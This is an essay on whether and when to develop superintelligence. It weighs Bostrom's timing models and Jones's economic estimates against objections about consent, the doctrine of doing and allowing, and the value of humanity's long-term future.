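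Governments and companies may also face dangers of their own. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the risk of deploying AGI with the danger that builds up while waiting. A government that fears a nuclear attack has more to lose by waiting than humanity as a whole does, so it may be willing to deploy AGI when the risk is still too high for everyone else. In Binder's model, publishing a new safety technique could therefore make a catastrophe more likely if it lowered the risk just enough to persuade such a government to go ahead.

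### Discounting and diminishing returns

Bostrom first makes his basic model more realistic by discounting the future, giving a year of life less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. Discounting makes a planner more cautious because a catastrophe would take away the near years, which keep most of their weight, while most of the benefits lie centuries away. If life after the launch were much better than life now, discounting could have the opposite effect, since an impatient person would want the better life to start soon.

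The second is to let extra years lose value as a life gets longer. Ten more years probably mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He models this with a standard utility function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where x is the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years and a larger γ means more aversion to risk. His main value for γ, 0.26, comes from health economics studies of ordinary human lifespans, so applying it to lives of many centuries is a considerable extrapolation.

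The table gives Bostrom's optimal delays if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. All of them assume a higher background death rate than the actual one, so using the actual rate would lengthen them.

| Version of the model | Risk 20% today | Risk 50% today | Risk 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
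| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns to life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result, and the delays do stay well short of a lifetime. But a planner who followed the last row of the table would still launch with a risk of about 18% to 21%, so the table is not advice to wait until AI is safe.

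### Stages and safety tests

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after powerful AI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts 1.3 years or less.

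That number follows from the combined length of the two fast stages, which is 1.3 years. Bostrom chose the stage lengths to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how fast safety research really progresses. If the pattern is right, though, a pause adds far more safety once the system exists than before. Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reflects his finding that it would often be best to hurry through the earlier years and then stop briefly before using the system widely.

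In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, each equally likely at the start. Whenever safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. Such tests help developers recognise a very dangerous system but barely help them distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

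In a scenario where powerful AI already exists and later safety work is slow, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later safety work is faster, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases, even these weak tests are better than fixing a launch date in advance, because developers can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones. As Bostrom notes, testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

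### Limits of the model

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and when he posted it on LessWrong he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He leaves out future generations and any value that AI systems' own lives might have. He imagines a planner who can pick a launch date, but in reality nobody controls the date, and an attempt to change it may go wrong. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. It could also push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent.

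A reader there pointed out that the model also omits outcomes that could be worse than death. In the model, people either live well for a very long time or die. But if a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. A planner who took this possibility seriously would be more cautious, though it's hard to say how much more.

Other readers asked about medicine that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if researchers found another way to slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If background mortality fell to 1/1,400 when powerful AI became available, the best pause would be 6.3 years, and halving the discount rate as well would raise it to about 15 years. If people were confident that a way to slow ageing would arrive within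 five years, it might already make sense to postpone superintelligence for half a century.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that he had modelled safety progress in detail but treated the most obvious alternative way of saving people as a side calculation. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that its treatments might be expensive. He thought AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. He added that wars and engineered pandemics could kill people during a long wait even if medicine improved. He said that if people could be safe from all of these dangers, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

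In the reply, he explains why he expects little from the alternative but still gives no probability. The main results implicitly set that probability at zero. This is too low, particularly if existing AI tools can help researchers study ageing, and any higher figure would make waiting more attractive.

### Money as well as lives

AI could also make people much richer. In 2024, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth. In one version of his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In another, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs.

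The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. A second car is worth less to most people than their first, and a tenth may be worth almost nothing. If this decline is fast, even enormous wealth doesn't justify much risk, because it would add little to the lives of people who are already comfortable, and they could lose a great deal.

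A rough illustration, not taken from the 2024 model, shows how large the effect can be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values the remaining 40 years of an average American at 180 times a year's consumption, or about 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. It sets curvature at 2. At that level, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only from 4.5 to 5.5, and nobody should accept a risk above 18% to get it. At a curvature of 1, a hundredfold rise in consumption would raise the value from 4.5 to 9.1, which would justify a risk of about 50%.

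Extra years of life, unlike extra income, do not lose their value just because a person is already rich. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left incomes unchanged, the break-even risk in this illustration would be 50%, however quickly extra income loses its value. When Jones let AI reduce mortality in his model, he was surprised to find that relatively large risks could be worth taking. So if we count only people alive today, the strongest reason for haste is probably better medicine rather than greater wealth.

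In a 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that companies will develop AI and estimates how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person.

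The best level of spending follows from a short formula:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

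Jones's fuller calculation gives a much higher figure. His main case has a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. He assumes that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran ten million simulations varying them. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

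The 15.8% figure leaves out future generations. If Jones gives some weight to as many future people as are alive today, it rises to 29.5%. His estimate gives even people who care only about the living a strong reason to pay for safety, but it doesn't settle whether to delay AI. If money can buy the same reduction in risk as a delay, spending it is the better choice on this view, since no patient has to wait longer for a cure.

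### Preferences and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the way Bostrom measures what people stand to lose, because people care about more than the years of well-being that Bostrom counts. Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. One could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers this a form of paternalism, which he does not favour when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

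Häggström also cares about future generations, which Bostrom's model leaves out. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But no opposing concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

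Even a mild willingness to sacrifice for future generations would change the results a great deal. A reader on LessWrong reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years. People would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years. Immediate launch was no longer optimal in any case the reader tested.

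Whether people have such a wish is less clear than Häggström suggests, because he is guessing and offers no survey. One defender of the paper cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The defender also argued that people's behaviour shows much more concern for their families than for the distant future. But people who don't find extinction uniquely bad could still reject a one-in-five chance of it, and neither side has asked people about that gamble.

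Bostrom answered similar objections from readers on LessWrong. He agreed that people have preferences his model leaves out, and said the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" set aside. He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality. He also thinks it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them.

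This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only the living counted. The charge has some merit. Bostrom writes in the abstract, without qualification, that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", even though the comparison with surgery holds only if one accepts the paper's assumptions. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom called that plausible. Still, he states his restriction to existing people in the title and explains it near the beginning, so a careful reader should not miss it.

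Häggström's last objection is about consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. On LessWrong, a reader objected that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, while in Bostrom's comparison a planner seems to choose for everyone. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks is useful to a patient whoever makes the decision. He also expects that the process that settles the matter will not be the most legitimate one, so people may still want to know in which direction to push.

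That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but on a single scale that counts only how many years people can expect to live, a launch without anyone's consent is exactly as good as the same launch with everyone's. Most people think a surgeon who operates on a patient against her will has wronged her, even if the operation was likely to lengthen her life. A patient who has to wait for a new treatment has not agreed to the delay either, but it is much less obvious that anyone has wronged her in the same way.

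## The view that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it

The doctrine of doing and allowing would explain why a patient whose surgeon ignores her refusal has a clearer complaint than one who has to wait for a new treatment. The surgeon does something to her, while people who delay a treatment seem only to fail to help. If the doctrine is true, a company can't justify deaths its AI causes merely by showing that the AI prevents slightly more deaths from disease.

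Everyday morality relies heavily on this idea. Most people think they may refuse to help a stranger if helping would wreck their own lives, but they don't think they may harm a stranger to avoid the same outcome. The philosopher Fiona Woollard told Richard Marshall in an interview that if we gave up such distinctions, morality would become either much more demanding or much more permissive than we think it is. But she also said philosophers usually view these distinctions with suspicion, if not scepticism. When someone's life is at stake, it can seem strange that it matters whether we do the harm or allow it.

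### Foot's rescue cases

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her cases, doctors have only enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thinks the doctors should save the five, although the one will die. But she thinks they may not kill a man and use his organs to save five others, even though one person would die and five would live in that case too.

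Foot rejects one possible explanation, that doctors who take a man's organs are aiming at his death while doctors who give the drug to others are not. In her counterexample, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. This example is the closest to AI, because nobody who builds AI to cure diseases wants it to kill people, and any deaths it caused would be side effects too. But the hospital knows its patient will die, whereas an AI company takes a risk.

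In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot imagines rescuers in a jeep hurrying to save five people from the tide. On the way they hear of another person in danger somewhere else. They don't have time to save him as well, so they drive on and he dies. Foot then changes the story so that this person lies trapped on a narrow road and is in no danger except from the jeep. The rescuers can now reach the five only by driving over him. In both stories, one person dies if they go on and five die if they don't, but Foot thinks they may go on only in the first.

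People disagree even about the simpler choices. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same journal in 1967, thought doctors who gave the whole supply of the drug to the one patient would wrong nobody. She accepted that the larger number was a good reason to help the five, but she didn't think the doctors had to act on it.

Foot explains her verdicts by the way a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to a harm. We already think in terms of such sequences when a coroner determines what somebody died of. Foot distinguishes four relations, which a house fire can illustrate:

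| Relation to the harmful sequence | Example | Doing or allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating: starting it | Setting fire to the house | Doing |
| Sustaining: keeping it going when it would have stopped | Adding fuel when the fire is about to go out | Doing |
| Enabling: removing an obstacle that would have stopped it | Wedging open a fire door | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent: not stopping it when one could | Leaving the extinguisher on the wall | Allowing |

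If Foot is right about enabling, people can allow harm by acting, as when they wedge open a door. Many philosophers disagree with her, because in some cases removing a barrier looks like plain killing.

Warren Quinn, who shared much of Foot's outlook, described a case that is difficult for her account. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace, but one day he rushes off to save some friends and the neighbour dies of cold. He has allowed the death, although no harmful sequence seemed to be under way when he left. In her survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard replies that the sequence need not have started already, as long as it is suitably independent of what the man does. She admits that "suitably independent" still needs to be explained. If she is right, it makes no difference whether a patient who dies during a slowdown was already ill when it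 began.

The best-known problem for Foot concerns a runaway tram that is about to kill five people. The driver may steer it onto a track where it will kill only one. Foot can explain this easily, because the driver will kill somebody whatever he does and should kill as few people as possible. But Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would merely allow five deaths if he did nothing. Many people think the bystander may turn the tram too. Foot answers that he diverts a fatal sequence rather than starting a new one, just as we may divert a flood to a place where fewer people will drown but may not start one to put out a fire.

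The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes philosopher Frances Kamm's variation, in which five people stand on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the tram, but it seems clear that he must leave it alone. So if he may turn it to save a larger number, he may do so despite the difference between doing and allowing harm. Building AI to cure diseases is more like starting a flood to put out a fire than like turning the tram, because any danger from AI would be a new one.

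### Why the difference might matter

Foot connects these cases with rights. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding goods or services from him. The man on the road has a negative right not to be run over by the jeep, and the needs of the five don't override it. The man elsewhere has at most a positive right to help, which the needs of the five do override. Even the strictest duty to help counts for less than a duty not to harm. Parents must feed their children, for example, but they may not murder someone to get the food.

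Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that negative rights must be stronger than positive rights because otherwise a person's body would not really be his own. If the two were equally strong, other people would be allowed to injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. They would have to leave him alone in other cases, but only because he stood to lose more. His own wishes would never settle the matter, and Quinn concludes that his body would seem "to belong to the human community". To have a real say over it, he must be able to refuse even when others need it more.

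Quinn's argument supports Häggström's demand for consent, because on this view a person's refusal to take part in a gamble can make the gamble wrong even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

However, Frances Howard-Snyder noticed a gap in Quinn's argument. He shows that people need some rights that don't give way to the greater needs of others, but not that these must be rights against interference. For example, we could give people a strong say over the top half of their bodies and a weak one over the bottom half. That would be a silly rule, but Quinn doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

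Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill the gap. She imagines Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital quickly. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would reach the hospital too late. It seems permissible for him to drive on. But if the boulder were blocking Bob's road, it would be wrong for him to push it down the slope onto Victor.

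Woollard says that someone does harm when a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows it when all such facts are background conditions. Bob's push is part of the sequence that kills Victor. If he drives on, the fact that his car is not in the boulder's path is only a background condition, like the absence of a wall.

She then describes two ways one person can intrude on another. If Bob pushed the boulder, he would intrude on Victor's body, which Woollard calls causal imposition. If morality required Bob to give up his life to stop the boulder, Victor's needs would intrude on Bob's body and belongings, which she calls normative imposition. For something to belong to a person, he needs protection against both. Other people must not damage it without his permission, and he must not have to hand it over whenever someone else could do more good with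 it. A strong rule against doing harm gives the first protection and a permission to allow harm gives the second, while a rule about the top and bottom halves of the body would give neither.

The protection can't be absolute. Whenever we speak, we make other people's eardrums vibrate slightly. Woollard also thinks that someone with a car may have to drive a heart attack victim to hospital, even if this damages the car. Without exceptions, the doctrine would forbid almost everything. Some philosophers argue that it does so even with them, because nearly any action could lead to unforeseeable harm.

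A critic could reply that our bodies belong to us only in some weaker sense, which doesn't distinguish between doing and allowing. Woollard answers that both protections are needed to recognise a person's relationship to his own body. This probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks that only outcomes matter. But it shows that such a person has to give up the belief, which most of us hold, that our bodies are ours in the stronger sense.

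In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Frances Kamm focuses on what the victim loses. If a passer-by fails to pull a man out of a river, the man loses only the life he would have had through her help. If she pushes him in, he loses a life he had independently of her. Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of someone than to what they could get only through that person's efforts.

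Alastair Norcross objected that a killer's victim also loses only what he would have had with the killer's help, since the killer could have helped by not killing him. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, replies that a killer can "help" in this way only because she is the one threatening him, and she threatens something he had without her. Someone who fails to rescue a person need not have threatened him.

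Kamm also denies that the stronger duty is simply a duty not to make things worse. A doctor must not kill a patient against her will, even if death would be in her interest. So for Kamm, showing that interference would make people better off is not always enough to justify it.

### Lives that people already have

Suppose an AI designs a virus that kills a healthy woman of forty. She loses the decades she would probably have lived if nobody had built the AI. Now suppose a man of the same age dies of pancreatic cancer during a slowdown. He may lose as many decades, but he could have had them only if a company had built a more capable AI and researchers had used it to find a cure in time. By Kamm's standard, only the woman has lost a life that was already hers.

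This distinction makes a large difference to Bostrom's model. People already have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, while the other 1,360 depend on the people who build it. Bostrom lets the possible gain of 1,360 years offset the possible loss of the 40. Someone who accepts the doctrine can agree that the extra years would be wonderful, but will want more than a favourable calculation to justify risking the 40 without people's agreement.

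Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, asks whether someone who would otherwise only let many people die may instead kill fewer. An AI company that wants to save patients at some risk to everyone else faces a version of this question. The doctrine counts against going ahead, as it does in the story of the jeep on the narrow road.

The comparison works best for a company that decides not to finish its own model, because the patients lose only help they could have had from that company. A government that forbids the work may be taking away help that somebody else was willing to give, so its action is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm.

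### Rachels's bathtub cases

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He was attacking a statement by the American Medical Association that condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of dying patients. He pointed out that a patient with incurable throat cancer may suffer longer if doctors withdraw treatment than if they give him a lethal injection.

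His best-known argument compares two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith creeps into the bathroom and drowns the child. Jones goes in with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

Rachels thinks the cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets someone die, and that Jones is no better than Smith. If the difference mattered in itself, the fact that Jones only stood there should at least partly excuse him, and Rachels finds this excuse grotesque. He thinks killing seems worse to us because the killings we hear about usually have terrible motives, while the people we hear of letting someone die are mostly humane doctors.

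Shelly Kagan rejects the doctrine but thinks Rachels's argument against it is a bad one. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters in one case, it must make a difference in every case, as though we found out how bad an act is by adding up points. But moral factors might combine in some other way, such as multiplication, where changing one number makes no difference if the other is zero. Kagan adds that we could also choose a pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die, as in Foot's story of the jeep. If one pair of cases could settle the question, we could prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't.

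Quinn replies that Rachels has confused how much it takes to justify an act with how much we should blame someone who had no justification. The police can enter your home for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen in doing so. Yet when the police break in without a good reason, this is at least as bad as an ordinary burglary. In the same way, killing could be harder to justify than letting die even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked.

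Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. Suppose the child could still be saved, but only if the man responsible suffered a great loss. She thinks it would be permissible to make Smith bear a loss as great as the one he tried to inflict, but wrong to demand as much of Jones. The test is ingenious, but people who see no difference between the two men in the original case may not see one here either.

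Quinn's reply is more convincing because it works even if Rachels is right about the bathtub. It also fits the AI debate better, since the main question there is whether the reasons for a slowdown are good enough, and hardly anyone favours one because he wants patients to die. But given Rachels's example, no one should use the doctrine as an all-purpose excuse. If a company shelved a cure to keep profiting from an older drug, it would hardly matter that the company had let people die rather than killed them.

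### Bennett's analysis

Jonathan Bennett thought that people who believe in the doctrine had not looked closely enough at the distinction behind it. His own account starts with all the ways someone could have moved at the time. Her connection with a harm is positive (roughly, doing) if most of those movements would not have led to it, and negative (roughly, allowing) if most of them would have. If a slug dies because she pours salt on it, her connection is positive, because almost anything else she might have done would have spared it. If it dies because she doesn't move it out of the path of a car, her connection is negative, because nearly everything she could have done would have had the same result.

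On this account, it is hard to see why the difference should matter morally. A death is no better or worse because there were many ways to bring it about. Bennett argues that killing seems worse to us because it is usually easy to avoid, while saving someone may take a lot of effort. If killing and letting die were equally easy to avoid, and everything else were the same, he thinks neither would be morally worse.

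Critics have found cases that Bennett's account seems to get wrong:

- If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so Bennett has to classify staying still as positive, although Henry seems only to allow the death.
- If Henry moves at all, a motion detector will set off the bomb. Almost everything he could do would kill Bill, so waving an arm comes out as negative, although Henry seems to kill him.
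- An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor, while a second assassin stands ready to do it if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so his connection with it comes out as negative. But he shot Victor.

Bennett replies that someone can do harm by keeping still, as when he finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there even though she can't breathe unless he moves. Bennett also suggests that Sassan affected when Victor died, but Howard-Snyder answers that we can set up the example so that the second assassin would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

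The Sassan case is the most damaging. Bennett never claimed that his distinction matched ordinary language exactly. But if it groups a man who shoots his victim with people who fail to help, showing that it has no moral weight reveals little about the distinction most of us care about.

His challenge is still fair, because anyone who believes in the doctrine should be able to explain what the difference is. Quinn says that we do harm when our most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow it when that contribution is an inaction. But Woollard complains in a survey that he never really explains what makes something an action. Woollard and Kamm go further by describing a difference that could plausibly matter, whether or not they have drawn the line in exactly the right place.

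### Framing and omission bias

Another line of attack comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about the number of people whom each plan would save, and the other read about the number who would die:

| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
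| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of plans, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the wording of a choice can change which of the two they see. Some critics suspect that this is also why doing harm seems worse than allowing it. In the debate about AI, we can likewise say that a slowdown would cause a million patients to lose their lives, or that a million patients would not receive a cure they don't have now.

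In a 1990 study of vaccination, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found a related pattern, which they called omission bias. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 per 10,000, but most participants gave a figure well below 9. The average among reluctant participants was about 5, so they would have let a child run nearly twice the risk rather than vaccinate.

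Kamm has two answers to the framing experiment. The first is an example in which a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote, because a plague of poisonous snakes will soon reach the town. He'll be too late unless he drives over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain why it seems wrong to drive on. Her second answer is that, except in cases where something else would have brought about the same harm, the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however the case is worded.

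Camilla Colombo thinks the second answer already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. But she doesn't think the experiment discredits the doctrine, since our intuitions may be reliable in clear cases even if wording can sway them in borderline ones. She sees the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding people who are especially responsible for a harm. It works well in standard cases and less well when a case is unusual or we know too little about it.

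That seems to describe well what goes wrong in the vaccination study. The parents treat the vaccine as a danger they would impose on the child, as if they were sacrificing one person for another. But the vaccine and the disease put the same child at risk, and the vaccine makes her safer overall. Someone can believe it is wrong to drive over a man to save five others and still think these parents are making a mistake.

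AI falls between the vaccine and jeep cases. Many of the people it might kill are also people it might cure, so a supporter of speed could say that delay is a kind of omission bias on a global scale. This argument is weaker for a healthy twenty-five-year-old, who could wait for a safer launch with little chance of dying in the meantime. Even if the gamble would be good for an adult, she is entitled to decide for herself, unlike a small child whose parents have to decide for her. Kamm's patient who doesn't want to die likewise has a right to refuse, whatever her doctor thinks is in her interest.

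Colombo's warning also applies to AI, which is an extremely unusual and poorly described case. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues give another reason for caution. They suggest that people's moral opinion of a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. People who already think a slowdown is outrageous may therefore be quicker to call it killing, and people who dislike AI companies may be quicker to blame them for every death in which an AI played some part.

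### Duties to help

Someone who holds this doctrine can still think that the deaths we allow matter. Foot thought there was "surely something wrong with us" for letting people starve in India and Africa, even though she thought sending them poisoned food would be worse. She also pointed out that a man can murder his own child by starving it. She claims that a reason may justify letting someone die without being strong enough to justify killing him.

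A duty to rescue can be strong too, particularly when helping takes little effort or sacrifice. Woollard told Marshall that someone who sees a child drowning in a pond must jump in even if this will ruin an expensive suit and make him miss a meeting worth £10,000. She thinks he must do so even if the rescue will almost certainly break his legs. But she thinks he need not give up his life, because a person who had to do that would no longer have much authority over his own body.

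She requires smaller sacrifices for distant people whom many others could also help, because there are so many of them that a duty to make large sacrifices for each would take over a person's whole life. But she still thinks people in rich countries should make regular contributions large enough for them to notice, and that most give far too little.

Someone who accepts all this still needs a serious reason to favour slowing AI. A company that could release a safe cancer drug tomorrow but withholds it for no good reason is like a man who lets someone drown rather than get his suit wet. A company that holds back a dangerous system has a much better defence, although it should still do what it can for the patients, such as sharing medical results that are safe to release. The doctrine also does not rule out taking risks with other people's lives for a large enough benefit. Foot expressly declined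 to say that we may never injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

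## The view that delay is minor beside the loss of humanity's future

Someone who thinks killing is no worse than letting die can still want to slow AI if she also cares about people who have not been born yet. Millions of patients may die during a delay, but if humanity died out, vastly more people would never live. In the best-known version of this argument, which concerns technology in general, Bostrom (2003, *Astronomical Waste*) asked what we lose by taking longer to develop very advanced technology and settle other star systems.

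### Lives lost per second

An advanced civilisation could support people with the energy from stars that now goes unused, so Bostrom counts every year of delay as a loss of lives that would have been worth living. He makes two estimates of the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own. The lower estimate assumes that future people will have biological bodies, while the higher one assumes that computers will simulate their minds. A star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so one star could run about 10²⁵ minds.

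| | Biological people | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People alive at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | More than 10¹³ | About 10²⁹ |

The last two rows assume that each person lives for about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. The "lost" lives in this calculation are those of people who never come to exist, so nobody dies. The higher figure also assumes that simulated minds can have experiences, and nobody knows whether they can. Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. Even on the lower estimate, settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

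This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion.

### Postponing the future and losing it

A delay takes a slice off humanity's future, while extinction takes all of it. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last T years, and that humanity has a probability S of surviving to settle it. Going ahead now gives an expected S × T years. Waiting D years, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point in that time, gives (S + 0.01) × (T − D). Waiting is better if

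D < 0.01 × T / (S + 0.01)

Since S + 0.01 can't be more than 1, any delay shorter than a hundredth of T is worthwhile. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a hundredth of one billion is ten million. Bostrom doesn't show his working, but this is presumably how he concludes that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He writes that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

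A newer estimate makes the loss from delay look even smaller. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of our reach each year. In *The precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year. A ten-year pause would then lose two billionths of humanity's potential, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.0000002 percentage points. When Barnett counted only people alive today, a ten-year pause had to lower the risk by 8.3 points to be worthwhile, about forty million times as much.

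Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) argues that whether a delay loses anything depends on what eventually ends humanity's future. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, a year's delay replaces one year at the final, much higher quality of life with another at today's. But if humanity ends because it invents something fatal, a year's delay also postpones the invention, so people get an extra year and miss nothing. In either case, as Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of bringing progress forward does not generally increase with the length of humanity's future, whereas the value of preventing extinction does.

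The argument depends on giving later lives the same weight as earlier ones. If we discounted the future at 3% a year, a year's delay would reduce its value by about 3%, and lowering risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only about four months. Bostrom thinks his conclusion holds under some discounting, but 3% is clearly too much. Forethought objects to such discounting because it makes speed look good only by neglecting what people lose later.

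The ten million years is not a practical suggestion either. Barnett points out that our descendants' values could change so much in that time that we might not admire the civilisation that finally settled the galaxies. Humanity would also have to survive the wait. Suppose a ten-year slowdown lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point, but left people exposed to nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that better AI would have prevented. If these added a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, they would cancel the gain. Someone who wants to minimise existential risk therefore has to compare all the risks, and in some circumstances should favour speed.

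### Counting only people who already exist

Bostrom's main argument depends on an impersonal view but not on utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty more than pleasure could also accept it, as long as she thinks that more of these things is better and that it makes no difference when they occur.

In the same paper, Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, first supposing that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive that year. He compares this loss to world poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

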